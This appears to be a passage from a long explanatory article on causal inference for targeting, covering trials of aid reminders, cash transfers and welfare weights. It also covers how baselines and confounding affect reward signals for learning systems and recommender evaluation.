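The 75% figure is probably a little optimistic, because it belongs to the best of several rules compared on the same students. The 95% confidence interval is 67% to 84% for that rule and 60% to 77% for the forest. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that targeting had limited practical value here. Reminders are cheap and there was no sign that they discouraged anyone, so the university could send them to everyone.

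### Why a simple model beat the causal forest

The simpler model works in two steps. A random forest first predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder, f(x), from the control group. A logistic regression then estimates

logit P(applies) = a + b × logit f(x) + β × t,

where t is 1 for students who got reminders and 0 for the rest, and logit p means log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The effect of the reminder on this scale, β, is the same for everyone. If β is 0.3, a is 0 and b is 1, a reminder raises a 5% chance of applying by 1.6 points, a 50% chance by 7.4 points and a 95% chance by 1.2 points. All the differences in estimated effect therefore come from differences in the predicted chance of applying.

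That chance is fairly easy to predict, since the researchers know whether each student in the control group applied. The causal forest has to find differences in effect by comparing reminded and unreminded students who resemble each other. In a group of 200 similar students, half of them reminded, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 7 points, as large as the average effect. Bigger groups reduce the noise but mix students who respond differently. The forest found real differences but exaggerated them. When its estimates for two groups differed by 10 points, the true difference was typically 6 to 8.

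The simple model avoids most of this noise by estimating a single number for the effect. To do so, it relies on a strong assumption, which happened to fit these students well. In simulations based on the same data, Athey and colleagues varied how much the effect differed between students for reasons unrelated to their chance of applying. The simple model did best when these differences were about as large as the forest had estimated or smaller, and the forest did best when they were three times as large. Halving the number of students favoured the simple model further.

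A third model combined the predicted chance of applying with the forest's estimates, using weights fitted to the data. In most of the simulations, it did nearly as well as the better of the other two models. On the real data, it did about as well as the simple model or slightly worse. This makes it a sensible choice for an organisation that doesn't know how much effects vary.

The simple model is an effect model that uses predicted outcomes as its main input, and it ranked students in the middle first, so its success doesn't support targeting by risk. Without the trial, nobody could have estimated β or checked whether the assumption held.

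### Cash transfers in Kenya

Aid programmes usually try to reach the poorest households. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) asked in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* whether those households also gain the most. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, had given about $1,000 to each household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen Kenyan villages. The figures below come from their 2022 working paper of the same title, which used data on 4,749 households.

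The researchers used 16 facts about each household, such as its size and major assets, to predict how it would fare without the money and how much the money would help. They compared the poorest half with the half predicted to gain most. Some households were in both halves.

| Outcome | Poorest half, without the money | Half with the largest gains, without the money | Extra gain from choosing the second half |
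|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | 31% below average | 25% above average | 51% of the average effect |
| Assets per person | 75% below | 58% above | 19% |
| Income per person | 43% below | 9% above | 18% |

The extra gains in the last column are for whole households, since each household received the same amount of money whatever its size.

Household size was by far the most important predictor. Larger households were better off per person and gained more from the money, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business. Households headed by young or old people were more often among the poorest, and those headed by middle-aged people were more often among those that gained the most. Everyone in the study was poor enough to qualify for aid, so we can't tell from the data whether households better off than these would have gained even more.

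Ordinary linear regression did badly here, even though the researchers fitted it separately to households with and without the money and included many combinations of variables. For the households it chose, it predicted consumption gains two and a half times as large as the causal forest predicted for its own choices. The actual gains of the regression's households were 20% smaller than those of the forest's. The model in the student study was simple in a more useful way, because it estimated only one number for the effect. The Kenyan regression estimated dozens of terms for each group and subtracted one noisy prediction from another, so it often chose households whose gains it had overestimated.

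The comparison also depends on the outcome measured. On an index of food security, which covers problems such as skipped meals, the poorest half gained as much as the half predicted to gain most. Haushofer and colleagues argue that this index behaves like a per-person measure, which favours small households when every household gets the same sum. On total household food consumption, the half predicted to gain most again gained about twice as much as the poorest half.

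### Five trials with weak predictors

Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, made the same comparison in five trials. The treatments were grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In each trial, they predicted untreated outcomes from the control group, estimated effects with a doubly robust method, and tested the rankings from each on held-out participants.

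Average benefit tended to rise with risk in every trial except job training, where it was flat. But the estimates were very uncertain, and targeting by risk was never clearly better than choosing at random. Targeting by effect clearly beat targeting by risk only in the trial of small classes. The estimates also favored targeting by effect in the job-training trial, though less clearly, and the other three trials showed no clear difference. Sharma and Wilder conclude that the recorded characteristics were too uninformative, or the trials too small, for a model to learn who benefits.

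They then tried to estimate what better data could achieve. They ranked people directly by their pseudo-outcomes, which use what happened to each person, instead of predicting effects from people's characteristics. With this ranking, targeting by effect easily beat targeting by risk in all five trials.

This test exaggerates the possible gain, because each person's actual outcome is used both to rank them and to score the ranking. Suppose a drug does nothing, half of all patients recover anyway, and a trial treats a random half. With correct outcome models, the pseudo-outcome is +1 for treated patients who recover and untreated patients who don't, and −1 for everyone else. Choosing the half with the highest values would appear to raise their recovery rate by 100 percentage points, when the true effect is zero. Better data may well make targeting by effect more useful, but this result doesn't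 show by how much.

The same problem affects the paper's conclusion that effect estimates are usually worth using even when they are confounded. To imitate confounded records, Sharma and Wilder removed from the data up to 40% of the treated people, starting with those who seemed to gain most, and up to 40% of the untreated people who seemed to have least to gain. Ranking by pseudo-outcomes still mostly did better than ranking by risk. When they used only real characteristics, the advantage in the Tennessee trial shrank as they removed more data, until the two rules were about equal.

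Athey and colleagues cite a similar comparison in medicine, a 2023 study by Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa that compared a "high-risk" and a "high-benefit" approach to treating high blood pressure. Blood pressure is a difficult test case, since Yadlowsky and colleagues could not show that any of five rankings beat a random order in two large trials of intensive treatment. If no ranking reliably identifies who benefits more, a large gap between two rankings needs confirmation in new patients.

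### Should the worst off come first even if they gain less?

A poor family that gains $50 may have a better claim to help than a richer one that gains $60. Economists often represent this view with welfare weights. They multiply each person's gain by a weight that is higher for people who are worse off, and rank people by the result. A programme should then choose the worse-off person if

weight of the worse off ÷ weight of the better off > gain of the better off ÷ gain of the worse off.

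In the invented hospital with three groups and 1,000 courses of a drug, treating group C prevents 10 deaths and treating group A prevents 150. A board that gave group C priority because its patients were in the most danger would have to value each death prevented there more than 15 times as much as one prevented in group A.

Haushofer and colleagues derive the weights from a curve that gives the value of consumption y per person:

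W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) ÷ α.

The higher α is, the faster the value of extra money falls as people become richer. At α = 0, a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. The researchers illustrate α with a gamble that has an even chance of paying $100 or nothing. Someone with α = 0 would value the gamble at $50, and someone with α = 0.015 at $33. Laboratory experiments in Nairobi suggest that people there have an α of about 0.001, which makes the gamble worth about $49 to them.

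If the aid agency had to choose between the two halves, it would prefer the poorest half only if α were high enough to make the gamble worth at most $36 to $38, depending on the outcome. If it could choose any mix of households, then even with an α of 0.015 it would give 64% of the places to households outside the poorest half when the outcome was consumption, and 41% when it was income. The published paper concludes that helping only the poorest is unattractive unless the agency's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

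By another common standard, these preferences are less extreme than that phrase suggests. Many economists assume that a dollar is worth twice as much to someone who has half as much. The poorest half consumed 45% less per person than the biggest gainers, so their gains should count about 1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.8 times as much. The biggest gainers' consumption rose 1.64 times as much, so the poorest half would come out slightly ahead. This rough calculation uses group averages, which ignore differences within each half. The case for including some households outside the poorest half is stronger than the case for replacing the poorest half with the biggest gainers.

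Sharma and Wilder instead asked how much extra weight high-risk people would need before targeting by risk became the better rule. They increased the weight steadily with a person's position in the risk ranking, and compared someone three-quarters of the way up with someone a quarter of the way up. With real characteristics and 5% of the data selectively deleted, the results were:

| Trial | Extra weight needed for risk to win |
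|---|---|
| Grants in India | None, since risk already did at least as well |
| Sore throats | None, since risk already did at least as well |
| Acupuncture | About 6 times |
| Small classes | About 12 times |
| Job training | No weight up to 100 times was enough |

These numbers are rough. For small classes, the required weight fell to about two when the researchers deleted 40% of the data, though it did not fall steadily. Still, a mild preference for the worst off usually isn't enough to justify targeting by risk when an effect model works well, although targeting by risk needs no special moral argument if that model works badly.

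Welfare weights can't represent every reason for putting the worst off first. They increase the value placed on a small gain, but they can't give any value to a gain of zero. Someone may believe that the neediest people have a right to be offered help first, whatever it achieves. Sharma and Wilder accept that an agency with this kind of view may be right to target need directly.

Low estimated effects can also be a reason to change the programme instead of leaving people out. In Kenya, households headed by widows and those with few working-age adults gained less from the money. Haushofer and colleagues warn that always favouring the people who gain most could deepen existing inequalities, and suggest that these households may need longer or different support. Athey and colleagues likewise suggest using effect estimates to find the students whom reminders don't help and design something better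 for them.

### Where risk did well and where it did badly

Risk was a poor guide when whatever put people at risk also stopped the treatment from working. Students who had left college were unlikely to apply for aid, and a text message did little to change that. Some poor Kenyan households had no one free to work or run a business, which kept them poor and also limited what they could do with the money. Risk is a better guide for a drug that blocks the main cause of a disease, because the drug can prevent the most harm in the patients at highest risk.

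The strength of the treatment also matters, because a weak one mainly affects people who are undecided. Whether those people are at high risk depends on how common the outcome is. In the advertising experiment that Fernández-Loría and Provost analysed, ranking people by how likely they were to buy without seeing the advertisement worked at least as well as ranking them by estimated effect. Most people who see an advertisement don't buy, so the most likely buyers are also the closest to being undecided. In the student experiment, the people least likely to apply were the furthest from being undecided. The phone company's customers don't fit this pattern, because the call had the opposite of its intended effect and their risk without it was almost the same in every group.

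An organisation can use risk modelling, the PATH statement's method of measuring the average effect within bands of predicted risk, to test whether the effect rises or falls with risk. When Athey and colleagues estimated effects using only students' predicted chance of applying, without assuming a particular curve, the resulting rule did much better than the full causal forest. If reminders raised the application rate by 2 percentage points in one band and 8 in another, a trial with about 2,000 students in each band would usually be enough to tell which band to remind first.

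## When does an observed outcome make a sound reward for a learning system?

The organisations in these trials estimated effects first and then chose whom to help. A learning system can skip the estimate. It takes an action, such as giving advice, and adjusts itself to get more reward, which is usually an observed outcome such as a recovery or a correct answer. If its own actions vary at random within each situation, it will still learn to prefer the action with the largest effect.

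### Why random actions make outcomes enough

Let x be the situation, π(a | x) the probability that the system takes action a in it, and Q(x, a) the average reward that follows. Higher rewards are better here, so a helpful treatment has a positive CATE. The system's random draw decides who gets which action, as in a randomised trial, so Q(x, a) equals E[Y(a) | x]. Now subtract the same number b(x), called a baseline, from every reward in that situation. With two actions,

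[Q(x, 1) − b(x)] − [Q(x, 0) − b(x)] = Q(x, 1) − Q(x, 0) = CATE(x).

The baseline b(x) cancels out when the system compares actions, so it doesn't change their ranking. If b(x) is zero, the system compares raw outcomes, and if b(x) is the average untreated outcome, it compares effects.

Policy-gradient methods rely on this. The simplest, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. After each case, it changes the system's parameters in proportion to

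(R − b(x)) × ∇ log π(A | x),

where A is the action taken, R is the reward, and ∇ log π(A | x) is the direction that makes this action more likely. The baseline's average contribution is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

b(x) × Σ π(a | x) ∇ log π(a | x) = b(x) × ∇ Σ π(a | x) = b(x) × ∇1 = 0.

Suppose a learning system chooses between two actions, treats with probability e(x), and receives the observed outcome as its reward. The average update to its log-odds of treating is e(x)(1 − e(x)) × CATE(x), where CATE(x) is the average effect of treatment for cases with features x. For a given e(x), the average update therefore depends on the effect of treating rather than on how good the outcomes are overall.

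The usual baseline is V(x), the average reward under the system's current policy. The advantage of action a is Q(x, a) − V(x). For treatment, the advantage equals (1 − e(x)) × CATE(x), and the R-learner is based on this relation.

A good baseline speeds up learning without changing what the system learns. Suppose 95% of patients recover with one option and 90% with another, and the system picks each half the time. Subtracting the average recovery rate of 92.5% from each reward cuts the variance of the updates by a factor of about 13, so the system needs about a thirteenth as many cases.

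### Comparing answers to the same prompt

When developers train a language model this way, the prompt is the situation and the answer is the action. The model can answer the same prompt many times, whereas a patient can't try a second treatment from the same starting condition. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes a method that uses these repeated answers by subtracting the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If one of four answers is correct, it gets 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong answer gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. If three are correct, each gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1. A correct answer therefore gets little credit on a prompt that the model usually answers correctly.

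GRPO, a popular training method, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Dividing doesn't change the ranking of answers to the same prompt, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) notes that it gives different prompts different weights. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the weight on a prompt with success rate p is close to 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)) in large groups. A one-percentage-point gain on a prompt the model gets right 1% of the time therefore counts about five times as much as the same gain at 50%. This matters because all prompts share the same model, and improving on some can reduce accuracy on others.

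### A better option that looks worse

The argument fails if someone else chose the actions for reasons related to the outcome. In an invented example, doctors advised 2,000 patients either to see a specialist or to manage alone, and everyone followed the advice.

| | Saw a specialist | Recovered | Managed alone | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 900 | 405 (45%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
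| Mild cases | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 1,000 | 840 (84%) |

The specialist raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points in severe cases and 5 in mild ones, or 10 on average. But the raw recovery rate is 34 points higher among patients who manage alone, so a system that compared raw rates would recommend managing alone to everyone. Only 1,200 of the 2,000 patients would then recover, compared with 1,340 under the doctors' choices and 1,400 if everyone saw the specialist.

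If the system had instead flipped a coin for each patient, 700 of the 1,000 it sent to the specialist would have recovered, along with 600 of the 1,000 it told to manage alone. The difference is the correct 10 percentage points, even if nobody recorded who was severely ill. The system would need a record of severity only to learn that severe cases benefit more.

With the doctors' records, the learning system needs to know severity to get even the direction right. Logs of how people use language models have the same weakness. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and rates its summaries highly. The ratings then partly reflect who chose the model. Programmers may also choose a different assistant for a difficult codebase, where any assistant would fail more often.

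### Reward models that leave out the situation

Developers often train a reward model to predict outcomes or ratings, then use its predictions as the reward. A reward model trained on the doctors' records without severity would score "see a specialist" at 0.50 and "manage alone" at 0.84.

Randomising the system's actions doesn't help, because the reward no longer depends on what happens to the patients it advises. Managing alone gets the higher score however often the system tries both pieces of advice on similar patients. A reward model that included severity would score the specialist higher in both groups, but other factors may be missing too. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists confounding by users' characteristics as a persistent problem in learning rewards from people's preferences.

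### Easy cases

Rewarding a system for observed outcomes can also lead it to choose cases where it helps less. Suppose an assistant can arrange specialist visits for 1,000 of the patients, and its reward is the number of them who recover. It will choose mild cases, because 950 of them would recover, compared with 450 if it chose severe cases. But 900 of the mild cases would have recovered without a visit, so the visits produce only 50 extra recoveries. Visits for severe cases would have produced 150.

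Crediting a system with recoveries that would have happened anyway only adds noise if the system just chooses between actions for a given patient, because both actions get the same expected credit. If it also chooses which patient to help, baseline differences between patients can change how its options rank. Subtracting the expected recovery without a visit, 30% for severe cases and 90% for mild ones, gives the right order. The developer could also reward the assistant for recoveries among all 2,000 patients, including those it doesn't help. That total is the policy value multiplied by 2,000, which is 1,350 if the assistant chooses the severe cases and 1,250 if it chooses the mild ones.

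### Imitating records that ended well

Another common approach is to keep only the successful records and train a model to imitate them. Of the 1,340 patients who recovered, 500 had seen the specialist. A model that imitated these records without knowing severity would recommend the specialist 37% of the time, down from 50% in the full data.

Including severity helps, but less than one might expect. By Bayes' rule,

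P(a | x, success) = P(a | x) × P(success | x, a) ÷ P(success | x).

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for rewards on any scale, combining how well an action worked with how often people took it. In mild cases, imitating the successes raises the share sent to the specialist only from 10% to 10.5%, although the specialist is the better choice for every mild case. If the system then handled new cases itself and retrained on its own successes, each round would multiply the odds of sending a mild case to the specialist by 95/90, and it would take 82 rounds for the share to go from 10% to 90%.

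That slow improvement depends on success being a yes-or-no outcome. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show what can happen otherwise with a game in which past players chose each of three actions equally often. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. A model that imitates only the records with a reward of 1 will gamble a third of the time, because a third of those records are lucky gambles. Its average reward is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17, while the safe action would give it 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the losing gambles are never among the records it imitates.

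Methods such as Decision Transformer train a model to predict the action from the situation and the eventual reward, then use it to choose the action that goes with a high reward. Paster and colleagues prove that this reliably achieves the requested result only if the result doesn't depend on luck in the environment. Their method, ESPER, groups records of similar behaviour so that a record's group is independent of luck, then labels each record with its group's average reward. In the gambling game, one group could include everyone who took the same gamble, whether they won or lost. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the best success rate was 81% with ESPER and 57% with ordinary reward labels.

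Hidden knowledge can mislead an imitator even when luck plays no part. In an example from Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, one box holds a prize and another a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. A model trained on the expert's records doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. But in the records, opening a box always led to the prize, so the model then predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is

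P(prize | do(open box 1)) = Σ P(prize | θ, box 1) × P(θ) = 1/2,

where θ is the location of the prize and "do" means that the model itself chose the box. The expert's choice was evidence about where the prize was, but the model's own choice isn't. Ortega and colleagues add that asking such a model for a high reward causes the same error, because it treats the request as evidence about the world.

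### Estimating a new rule's value from logs

Sometimes a developer has only old records, and wants to know how a new rule π would do. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, compare three estimates. The direct method averages a reward model's predictions r̂ for the actions that the new rule would take. Inverse-propensity weighting uses the weights π(Aₖ | Xₖ) ÷ pₖ, where pₖ is the old rule's probability of taking the recorded action. The doubly robust estimate adds a weighted correction for the reward model's errors, as the DR-learner does:

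V̂ = (1/n) × Σ [ r̂(Xₖ, π) + (π(Aₖ | Xₖ) ÷ pₖ) × (Rₖ − r̂(Xₖ, Aₖ)) ],

where r̂(Xₖ, π) is the reward model's average prediction under the new rule. Applied to the rule "everyone sees the specialist", whose true recovery rate is 70%, the estimates are:

| Method | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|
| Reward model without severity | 50% |
| Weighting, correct probabilities (90% and 10%) | 70% |
| Weighting, probabilities wrongly set to 50% | 50% |
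| Doubly robust, reward model without severity, correct probabilities | 70% |
| Doubly robust, reward model with severity, probabilities wrongly set to 50% | 70% |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | 50% |

The correct probabilities are especially valuable when the old system logged them, because they can correct for factors missing from the log. Suppose a triage program had made the original decisions at random, with probabilities that depended on severity, and had saved only the probabilities. Weighting by them would still give 70%, even though the log didn't include severity. Doctors don't record such probabilities. An analyst who estimated them from records without severity would put them at 50% for everyone and get the wrong answer.

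Weighting works less well when a flexible system uses the estimate as its reward. *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (2022) discusses an earlier argument that complex rules can overfit the logged probabilities. For example, a rule could memorise the 2,000 patients, repeating the recorded advice for everyone who recovered and reversing it for everyone else. Its estimated recovery rate would be

(405 ÷ 0.9 + 30 ÷ 0.1 + 95 ÷ 0.1 + 810 ÷ 0.9) ÷ 2,000 = 130%.

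The remedy proposed in that earlier work is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. That would lower the estimate to 100%, which is a possible value but still wrong, so the developer also needs to test the rule on separate records.

When actions come in long sequences, a few sequences can also dominate the estimate because their weights are far larger than the rest. A language model's answer may contain 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, and its weight is the product of 1,000 ratios, one per token. If the new model is 1% more likely than the old one to produce each token, the weight is about 21,000. If it's 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004.

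### Why a baseline matters with old data

To avoid such weights, developers often train on old answers without correcting for where they came from. The baseline then changes what the system learns. If an old policy μ produced the data and b(x) is lower than every action's average reward, unweighted REINFORCE settles where

π(a | x) is proportional to μ(a | x) × (Q(x, a) − b(x)).

For the mild cases, this gives:

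| Baseline | Share sent to the specialist, trained on the doctors' records | Trained on the system's own random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5% | Approaches 100% |
| 80% | 14.3% | Approaches 100% |
| 89% | 40% | Approaches 100% |

With a baseline of zero, the system imitates the successes. Using the average reward in the records, 90.5%, would lead it to choose the specialist here, but this baseline can fail with three options. Suppose the options have recovery rates of 95%, 92% and 88%, and doctors used them in 5%, 45% and 50% of cases. If the system has a separate adjustable score for each option, each score rises in proportion to how often doctors used that option multiplied by how far its recovery rate exceeds the average. The system ends up choosing the 92% option because the 95% option is too rare in the records.

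Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask which updates of this kind leave the best policy unchanged once the system has reached it. They find two possibilities. One is to weight whole answers, with the instability just described. The other is to penalise the system for moving away from a reference model and to use a particular baseline. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy π* satisfies

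R − β × log(π*(answer) ÷ π_ref(answer)) = the same constant for every answer to a prompt.

If the baseline is the average of the left-hand side over the old answers, every answer's adjusted reward is zero at the best policy, however often the answer appears in the data, so training no longer changes the policy. The drawback is that "best" now includes staying fairly close to the reference model. Cao and colleagues also show that shifting this baseline by a constant can make the system more cautious about answers that are rare in the data.

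*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports that the naive method substantially reduced a language model's accuracy on maths problems as its training data became more off-policy.

### Keeping some actions random

A system can avoid depending on old records by continuing to randomise, which also lets it detect changes that a fixed policy would miss, as in the ECMO example. Suppose it sends most of the 2,000 patients to the specialist but tells a random 5% to manage alone. On average, 10 of those 100 patients do not recover but would have with the specialist. The group's recovery rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the system would also be slow to detect a change. Randomising is much easier to justify when the choice is between two wordings of a reminder.

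Language models offer a way to get more from a small experiment, because a developer can rerun them on saved prompts. Jin and Syrgkanis propose assigning models at random to a few users and learning from their ratings a score r*(x, m) for a piece of text m in context x. The value of model a in that context is then

q(x, a) = E[r*(x, M)], with M drawn from the texts that model a produces for x.

The large log of ordinary use can make the estimate more precise, but the comparison doesn't rely on it to remove bias. The method assumes that a model affects the outcome only through its text, and that the text depends on the user only through the saved context. It therefore applies to single answers but not to long conversations, where users keep influencing what the model writes.

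### Difference rewards for teams

When many agents share one outcome, each agent's contribution is hard to detect. Suppose 100 assistants each advise one patient, and each gets the total number of recoveries as its reward. One assistant's better advice raises the expected total by 0.1, while luck among the other 99 patients shifts the actual total by almost 5. The assistant needs about 100 times as many rounds to learn from the total as from its own patient's outcome.

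An agent's own results aren't always a sound reward, because its actions may affect other agents' results. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, illustrate this with six drivers and two routes. Each route has one stretch where the delay is 10 times the number of drivers on it and another where the delay is 50 plus the number of drivers. With three drivers on each route, everyone's delay is 30 + 53 = 83. A new road then connects the two faster stretches, with a delay of 10 plus the number of drivers on it. If each driver minimises their own delay, two end up on each of the three routes now available, and everyone's delay rises to 92.

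A difference reward gives each agent credit only for what its action changes. If G is the team's result, z is everyone's actions and c is a fixed default action for agent i, such as staying home, then

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by c).

The second term is a baseline that doesn't depend on what agent i did, so an action that raises Dᵢ also raises G. A driver on the new road has a cost of 92 and would have a cost of 93 on an old route, so a selfish driver stays. But that driver adds 153 to the group's total cost, compared with 125 on an old route. With a difference reward, the driver would switch, then the other driver on the new road would too, and everyone's cost would return to 83. In Wolpert and Tumer's simulated computer networks, costs were up to 32% higher when each router chose the shortest path than when routers used rewards based on this theory.

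In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert tested several such rewards on agents that had to pick a set of faulty sensors whose errors cancelled out. Agents rewarded with the team's result did worse than a simple search. The best reward was the team's result minus its average over the agent's own possible actions, a kind of advantage. With 1,000 agents, it beat the simple search by a factor of about twenty.

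It is hard to work out what the team would have achieved without the agent. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) deleted one language model's findings and had another model write the final report again. The change in quality depended partly on how well the second model handled an unfamiliar, incomplete input. Rerunning the team without each member in turn also takes a lot of computation, which *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tries to avoid by reusing answers the models have already produced. And if two agents spot the same fracture, each gets a difference reward of zero for it, because the report would have mentioned it anyway.

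### Taking luck out of the reward

Some factors that affect an outcome become known only after the action. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly with children she has just met but wins because her teammate Megan is very good. An ordinary baseline is calculated as if Megan were average, so the win makes all of Alice's mistakes more likely in future. A baseline that included Megan's skill, which became clear during the game, would have predicted the win and given Alice almost no credit.

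Mesnard and colleagues prove that a baseline V(x, Φ) can use later information Φ without causing bias if, in a given situation, Φ is independent of the action. Knowing Φ then doesn't change the probability of each action, so the baseline still contributes zero on average. For a patient advised to see a specialist, Φ could include a genetic test result that arrives the following week. It couldn't include whether the patient saw the specialist, because the advice caused that. If it did, the baseline would subtract the benefit of the visit from the reward and leave no credit for the advice, just as adjusting for later cholesterol hides part of a statin's benefit.

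The method learns Φ from the record of each episode. Training rewards Φ for helping to predict the reward and penalises it if a separate network can use it to guess the action. One test was a game in which picking up a key lets the player open a door much later for a reward of 1. In between, the player collects ten apples, worth either 1 or 10 each depending on the episode, so the apples' total value varies randomly by far more than the key's reward. The new method learned to pick up the key reliably, while a standard one needed about three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. In a simpler task with almost no randomness, the new method did worse than the standard one because its Φ wasn't perfectly independent of the action, so it attributed some of the system's own success to chance.

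A developer who can rerun an episode can hold much of the luck fixed directly. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) do this in *Same Luck, Different Choice* for language models that answer questions by searching a fixed set of documents. They change one decision, such as a search query, and replay the rest of the episode with the same random numbers. The difference between the two results has the same average as with fresh random numbers, but its variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. The share of decisions that got credit in the wrong direction fell from 21.7% to 6.9%. The smaller of two models averaged 42.7% accuracy on seven sets of questions, compared with 37.4% under GRPO, which gives every step of an episode the same credit. The method generated 1.7 times as much text as GRPO in training, but doubling GRPO's text raised its accuracy only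 to 38.1%.

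## What has happened when systems were trained on observed outcomes?

Much of the evidence comes from recommender systems, which choose the products, songs or films to show each person. Their training usually rewards clicks, purchases or time spent watching. People often click on or buy things they would have found without help, so a recommender can get a high reward while having little effect on what people do.

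### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, tried to measure how often this happens on Amazon. They used browsing records that 2.1 million people had agreed to share, covering 23.4 million visits to product pages over nine months. About 30% of these visits came from clicks on recommendations. But someone who looks at winter gloves and then clicks on a recommended hat may have been about to search for a hat anyway.

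Sharma and colleagues couldn't randomise Amazon's recommendations, so they looked for natural experiments in the logs. They found over 4,000 products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the products recommended on their pages stayed steady. Suppose a page normally gets 1,000 visits and 120 clicks on a recommended product. One day it gets 5,000 extra visits but only 150 extra clicks. Since 3% of the extra visitors clicked, the recommendation presumably causes about 30 of the usual 120 clicks, and the other 90 come from people who already wanted the recommended product. In the real data, they estimated that at least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened anyway.

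That figure covers only one type of recommendation ("Customers who bought this also bought") and products with sudden surges in visitors, who may browse less than regular visitors. In a randomised experiment cited in the same paper, a Latin American shopping site switched recommendations on or off for 600,000 users. The effect was also modest, with recommendations raising page views per user by 5% to 9%. Simple click counts usually credit recommendations with 10% to 30% of a site's activity.

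### Correcting for what people choose to rate

A recommender's records also leave out most outcomes, because people mainly watch and rate things they expect to like. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) compare showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug. They weight each rating by the inverse of the probability of observing it.

"Recommendations as Treatments" first used simulated film ratings to compare two flawed sets of predictions. One set gave five stars to some films that deserved one, while the other gave five stars to the same number of films that deserved four. Across all ratings, the first set was about four times worse, with an average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026. But on the ratings that the simulated users had revealed, the first set seemed far better (0.011 against 0.173), because hardly anyone had rated a bad film. Weighting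 each revealed rating by the inverse of its probability of being revealed recovered the correct errors.

The researchers then trained models on real ratings that people had volunteered, and tested them on ratings of randomly chosen items. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99 for songs on Yahoo, and from 1.20 to 1.09 for coats in a mock online shop with 290 participants. Because the test items were chosen at random, these results are good evidence that weighting improves predictions of what people like. They aren't evidence about whether recommending an item changes what people do, since a listener may love a song they already play every day.

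### Training on the effect of a recommendation

*Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey, describes a 2019 method by Masahiro Sato and colleagues that aims at this effect. The method sorts past cases into four groups, by whether the system recommended the item and whether the person responded, and samples from these groups to learn uplift. It didn't account for the fact that shops don't promote items at random. Sato, Takemori and colleagues (2020) added inverse-propensity weights to correct for this in *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation*.

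They tested the methods in a simulation built from 93 weeks of purchases by 2,500 customers of a retailer, treating products in the weekly mailer as recommendations. They simulated promotions both as the retailer had made them and with a strong bias towards each customer's favourite products. The table gives the number of extra purchases caused by every 100 recommendations:

| What the method learns | Retailer's own promotions | Promotions biased towards favourites |
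|---|---|---|
| Who buys what | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| Uplift, without weights (2019 method) | 6.0 | 26.3 |
| Who buys after a recommendation, with weights | 8.7 | 27.1 |
| Uplift, with weights | 9.0 | 26.7 |

Both uplift methods did better than ordinary purchase prediction. But the third method, which doesn't subtract what people would have bought anyway, did about as well as the weighted uplift method. So most of the gain over ordinary prediction didn't depend on that subtraction. The researchers tuned every method using the true effects, which a real shop wouldn't know.

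In a later simulation, Sato (2021), in *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations*, found that the model whose recommendations sold best had the smallest effect:

| Model | Purchases per 100 recommendations | Purchases caused by the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase ranking | 18.7 | 3.0 |
| Uplift method from 2019 | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Method that compares similar customers | 13.6 | 5.1 |

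A company that chose between these models by sales of recommended items would pick the worst one, even in a randomised test. Sato shows that it should count all purchases, including those of items the model didn't recommend:

total purchases = purchases that would have happened anyway + effect of the recommendations.

If the company assigns customers to models at random, the first term is the same for each group on average, so any difference comes from the recommendations. But the comparison is noisy, because customers vary a great deal in how much they buy anyway. Sato suggests showing each customer a mix of items from two models' lists, which needed fewer users in the simulations.

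### Live tests of recommenders

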